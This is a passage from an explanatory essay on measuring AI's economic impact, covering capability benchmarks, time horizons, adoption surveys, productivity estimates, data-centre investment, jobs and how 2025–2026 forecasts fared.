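| Products | Uplift studies | Whether people work better or faster with a product | Whether their employer gains |
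| Early adoption | Surveys | How many people or firms use AI | What difference it makes to their work |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes in output, productivity and jobs | Whether AI caused them |

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve arrange public data in almost the same order: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption, then productivity and labour. They concluded in July 2026 that the United States was still in a buildout phase, with no broad displacement of workers.

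### Methods

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best and more than the earlier trend predicted. Epoch had estimated that trend at about 14 points a year, so five points equal about four months of progress. But points have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say how many more jobs a model with 174 points can do than one with 169.

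METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates this time for each task and fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

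In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, so the horizon doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone for a day. The measurements are also rough for long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

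Progress on open-ended work looks weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### Products

Uplift studies test products on the people who use them. Soto and colleagues write that these experiments consistently find productivity gains, but they overlook METR's first trial, in which AI made programmers slower. They also warn that a 10% improvement on one task may not help a firm much if another step is the bottleneck, as code review became at Anthropic.

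The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project on its own. The projects are real ones that people were paid to do, and an agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

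An increase like this could matter more to buyers than it first appears. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $100, and the customer hires the freelancer if the attempt fails. The expected cost is then

$120 + (1 − p) × $500

where p is the agent's chance of success. Trying the agent first saves money only if p is above 24%.

| Chance of success | Expected cost | Compared with $500 for the freelancer |
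|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $607.50 | $107.50 more |
| 21% | $515 | $15 more |
| 41.3% | $413.50 | $86.50 less |

In this example, an improvement from 2.5% to 21% gives customers no reason to switch, but the next improvement gives them one. Adoption could therefore stay low through years of progress and then rise suddenly. Better models can speed up diffusion in this way, although the customer still needs someone who can tell good work from bad.

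The Oslo Manual, the guide to innovation statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Eurostat, defines a product innovation as a new or improved good or service that differs significantly from a firm's earlier ones and that the firm has introduced on the market. An AI agent that scores highly on test projects doesn't qualify until a firm puts it on the market. ChatGPT Agent qualified on the day of its launch, even though most of its weekly users soon left. A count of innovations therefore shows what firms are selling but not how well it works.

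Epoch AI tried to measure usefulness directly by giving six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research organisation can't represent the economy, but the result is a reason not to read the index as a measure of finished work.

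### Adoption: who counts as a user

Estimates of American AI use range from under a fifth to more than three-quarters, partly because surveys measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks about their AI use. The Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals' use of generative AI, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty collects answers from executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. *高盛AI报告* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report, gives a later figure for firms. Gallup surveys employees, and for *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit.

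| Survey | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | Late 2026 | 25% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use it daily | November 2025 | 12% |
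| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 2026 | 37% |

Firm size explains part of the difference. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it.

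Weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises the share only from 18% to 32%, according to a Census paper described in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. That is still 46 percentage points below the executives' 78%. Allen thinks sampling and weighting are probably the main reason the survey results differ, but much of the remaining gap presumably comes from how the surveys word their questions and who answers them. An executive may count a pilot project that another respondent would ignore, and may feel pressure to report that the firm is keeping up.

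Measured AI use depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about any business function. The reported share of manufacturers using AI rose by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points, between the old series and the new. Much of that rise came from the change in the question, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in manufacturers' AI use.

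Comparing answers to the same question over time is more informative. Gallup's figure for daily use was 8% in mid-2025, so it doubled in little more than a year. On the logistic measure used earlier for electric motors, with a ceiling of 100%, daily use grew at a rate of about 0.6 a year, compared with 0.14 for the motors. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and daily use might level off well below 100%. But so far, individual workers are taking up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors.

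Firms' plans suggest steadier growth. According to CFi.CN, 28.2% of firms expect to use AI within six months, just above the current 25%. Firms predicted their use in the first half of 2025 fairly accurately, so these plans are some evidence of future use.

### From hours to productivity

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as a daily user, so measuring AI's effect on work requires data on hours of use. In the November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35% of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also uses a survey of executives and describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

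The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to lists of job tasks, so it doesn't rely on people's memory. Soto and colleagues report that use is heaviest in software development, technical writing and analysis. The index shows where people find AI useful, but it covers only one company's customers and doesn't measure what share of the country's working time involves AI.

Given that share, a simple formula estimates the gain in productivity:

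productivity gain = share of work hours assisted by AI × time saved per assisted hour

Narayanan's slides put the share of work hours assisted by AI at 0.5 to 3.5% and the resulting gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI accomplishes what would otherwise take an hour and a quarter, since 0.125/0.5 and 0.875/3.5 both equal 0.25.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and forecasts 12% by 2027. In the table, these shares of tasks count as shares of hours, and the saving stays at 25%.

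| Share of hours assisted | Productivity gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (bottom of Narayanan's range) | 0.125% |
| 3.5% (top of Narayanan's range) | 0.875% |
| 5.7% (end of 2025) | 1.4% |
| 12% (Todd's forecast for 2027) | 3% |
| 40% (illustration) | 10% |

The newer figure raises the estimated gain well above Narayanan's range. But these are gains in the level of productivity, so 1.4% spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

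The assumed saving is less certain than the share of hours. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman guesses that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If 5.7% of hours involved AI, that implies a saving of only about 9% per assisted hour. AI may save less time than people think, or workers and firms may not turn all of the saved time into output. Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive, which fits either explanation.

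The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same jobs in the same way, so it leaves out new drugs, reorganised companies and services that nobody could offer before. Economists disagree about how much such changes could add. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu, who finds it difficult to arrive at very large gains from the tasks that current models can do, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains".

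### GDP and the data-centre boom

AI's largest visible effect on the economy so far comes from building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumes that the United States imports three-quarters of this investment, and imports don't count towards GDP. The extra investment therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the boom's total effect to about 0.6%.

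These figures are much less dramatic than one that circulated a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only subtracted the investment, while the newer estimate also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that extra demand brings.

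Neither figure measures diffusion. Building a data center adds to GDP even if its chips are never put to good use. Furman leaves any productivity gains from AI out of the simulation, and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

### Productivity

American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to Furman's calculation in Feng's article. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that productivity growth slowed in 2026. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity, which also takes account of capital, fell.

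Comparing industries should help show whether AI is raising productivity, because AI ought to affect banks and software firms before construction companies. Soto and colleagues divide industries by their exposure to AI and find that productivity has grown faster in the exposed ones. This difference in growth would be better evidence if it were widening, but it has been fairly consistent over time, so it may have little to do with AI.

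Official statistics also have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity, but the result depends on choices about timing.

Even a real effect might take years to detect in national averages. Suppose productivity growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If AI raised average growth by d points, we would need about

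(1.645 × 1.2 / d)²

years of data before the difference was larger than chance would usually produce. For half a point a year that is almost 16 years, and for one point it is about four. National data can therefore rule out an explosion quickly, but they can't yet distinguish a modest gain from none.

### Jobs

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The count for October was about 1,200. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the total with 319,000 new data-centre construction jobs. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings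 are finished.

Layoff announcements are poor evidence for or against job losses from AI. A company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Mihov thinks many technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse to cut jobs. Other firms may shrink by not replacing people who leave, which layoff counts don't include.

Hiring shows clearer signs of change. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Wilkins reports that Goldman also finds weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. If this pattern persists and spreads, it will be evidence that firms are adapting faster than the productivity figures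 indicate, because they will have changed whom they hire before their output rises much.

So far the changes are narrow. In the Census paper, about two-thirds of firms that used AI mainly used it to assist with tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts related to it. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman considers the wave only delayed. That may be right, but the forecast is hard to test if its date can always be moved back.

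### The productivity J-curve

Low measured productivity might mean that AI isn't helping much, or that firms are investing in changes that statisticians don't count. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the second pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce one unit of output a year. If five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI, output falls to 95 units and measured productivity drops by 5%. The firm has gained a valuable new way to work, but its measured output doesn't include that. If the redesign later lets the 100 workers produce 110 units in total, measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point. Measured productivity therefore exaggerates both the loss during the redesign and the gain after it.

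Furman divides firms into three groups, according to Feng. Some have hired people to explore AI but haven't yet learned to use it well, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't adopted it on a serious scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained substantially. If the explorers made up 20% of the economy and lost 2% of their productivity, while the successful firms made up 10% and gained 5%, the average gain would be 0.1%, too little to notice. If the explorers eventually did as well as the successful firms, the average gain would rise to 1.5% with no new adopters.

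The J-curve makes it unsafe to conclude from today's figures that AI has little effect. But it also lets optimists defend almost any forecast by attributing disappointing productivity to hidden investment. To hide a true gain of 3%, firms would have to devote about 3% of all work to uncounted redesign, the equivalent of roughly five million American workers. Surveys of staff time, training and consultants should be able to detect that much work. Early adopters should also recover first. If firms that began redesigning their work in 2023 still show no improvement by 2028, hidden investment will be a poor explanation.

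### How the forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts for several stages of AI progress over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress in AI methods. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, concerning the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

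Revenue also beat expectations. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Even *AI 2027* forecast annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company by September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

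Forecasts of AI use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

"Almost everyone" may be too strong. In another set of forecasts for the end of 2025, reviewed by Epoch AI, the median prediction was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Progress has also been slower than in the most aggressive scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

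Forecasters underestimated progress in methods but not effects on the whole economy, as we would expect if the stages are separate. This only weakly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because their opponents didn't expect large economic effects by 2026 either.

The revenue figures are harder to dismiss, since customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if American customers paid all of it and got three dollars of value for every dollar, the benefit would be less than 1% of GDP. A few heavy users, such as software firms, could also account for much of the spending.

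### What would count against slow impact

Evidence against the forecast of slow impact has to come from changes in how people work and what they produce. A new benchmark record wouldn't count against it, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to improve quickly. More data centres wouldn't either, nor would higher revenue by itself.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for lasting changes in employment among exposed groups, productivity gains that accompany AI investment, and a widening productivity gap between exposed and less exposed industries. The widening gap would be especially persuasive if it opened soon after a major improvement in models and was largest among firms that used them heavily, because that would show better models speeding up the later stages. If only a few firms gained and the others took decades to copy them, the forecast could still be right for the economy as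 a whole.

Hours of AI use should give an earlier sign of AI's economic impact than GDP. If the assisted share of work doubled every two years from 5.7% at the end of 2025, it would reach 40% in the second half of 2031. At a time saving of 25%, American productivity would then be about 10% higher than without AI, less than nine years after ChatGPT's release. That would be hard to reconcile with a forecast of gradual change over decades. If the share instead stalled at around 12% while METR's time horizons kept doubling, the forecast of slow impact would look much stronger.
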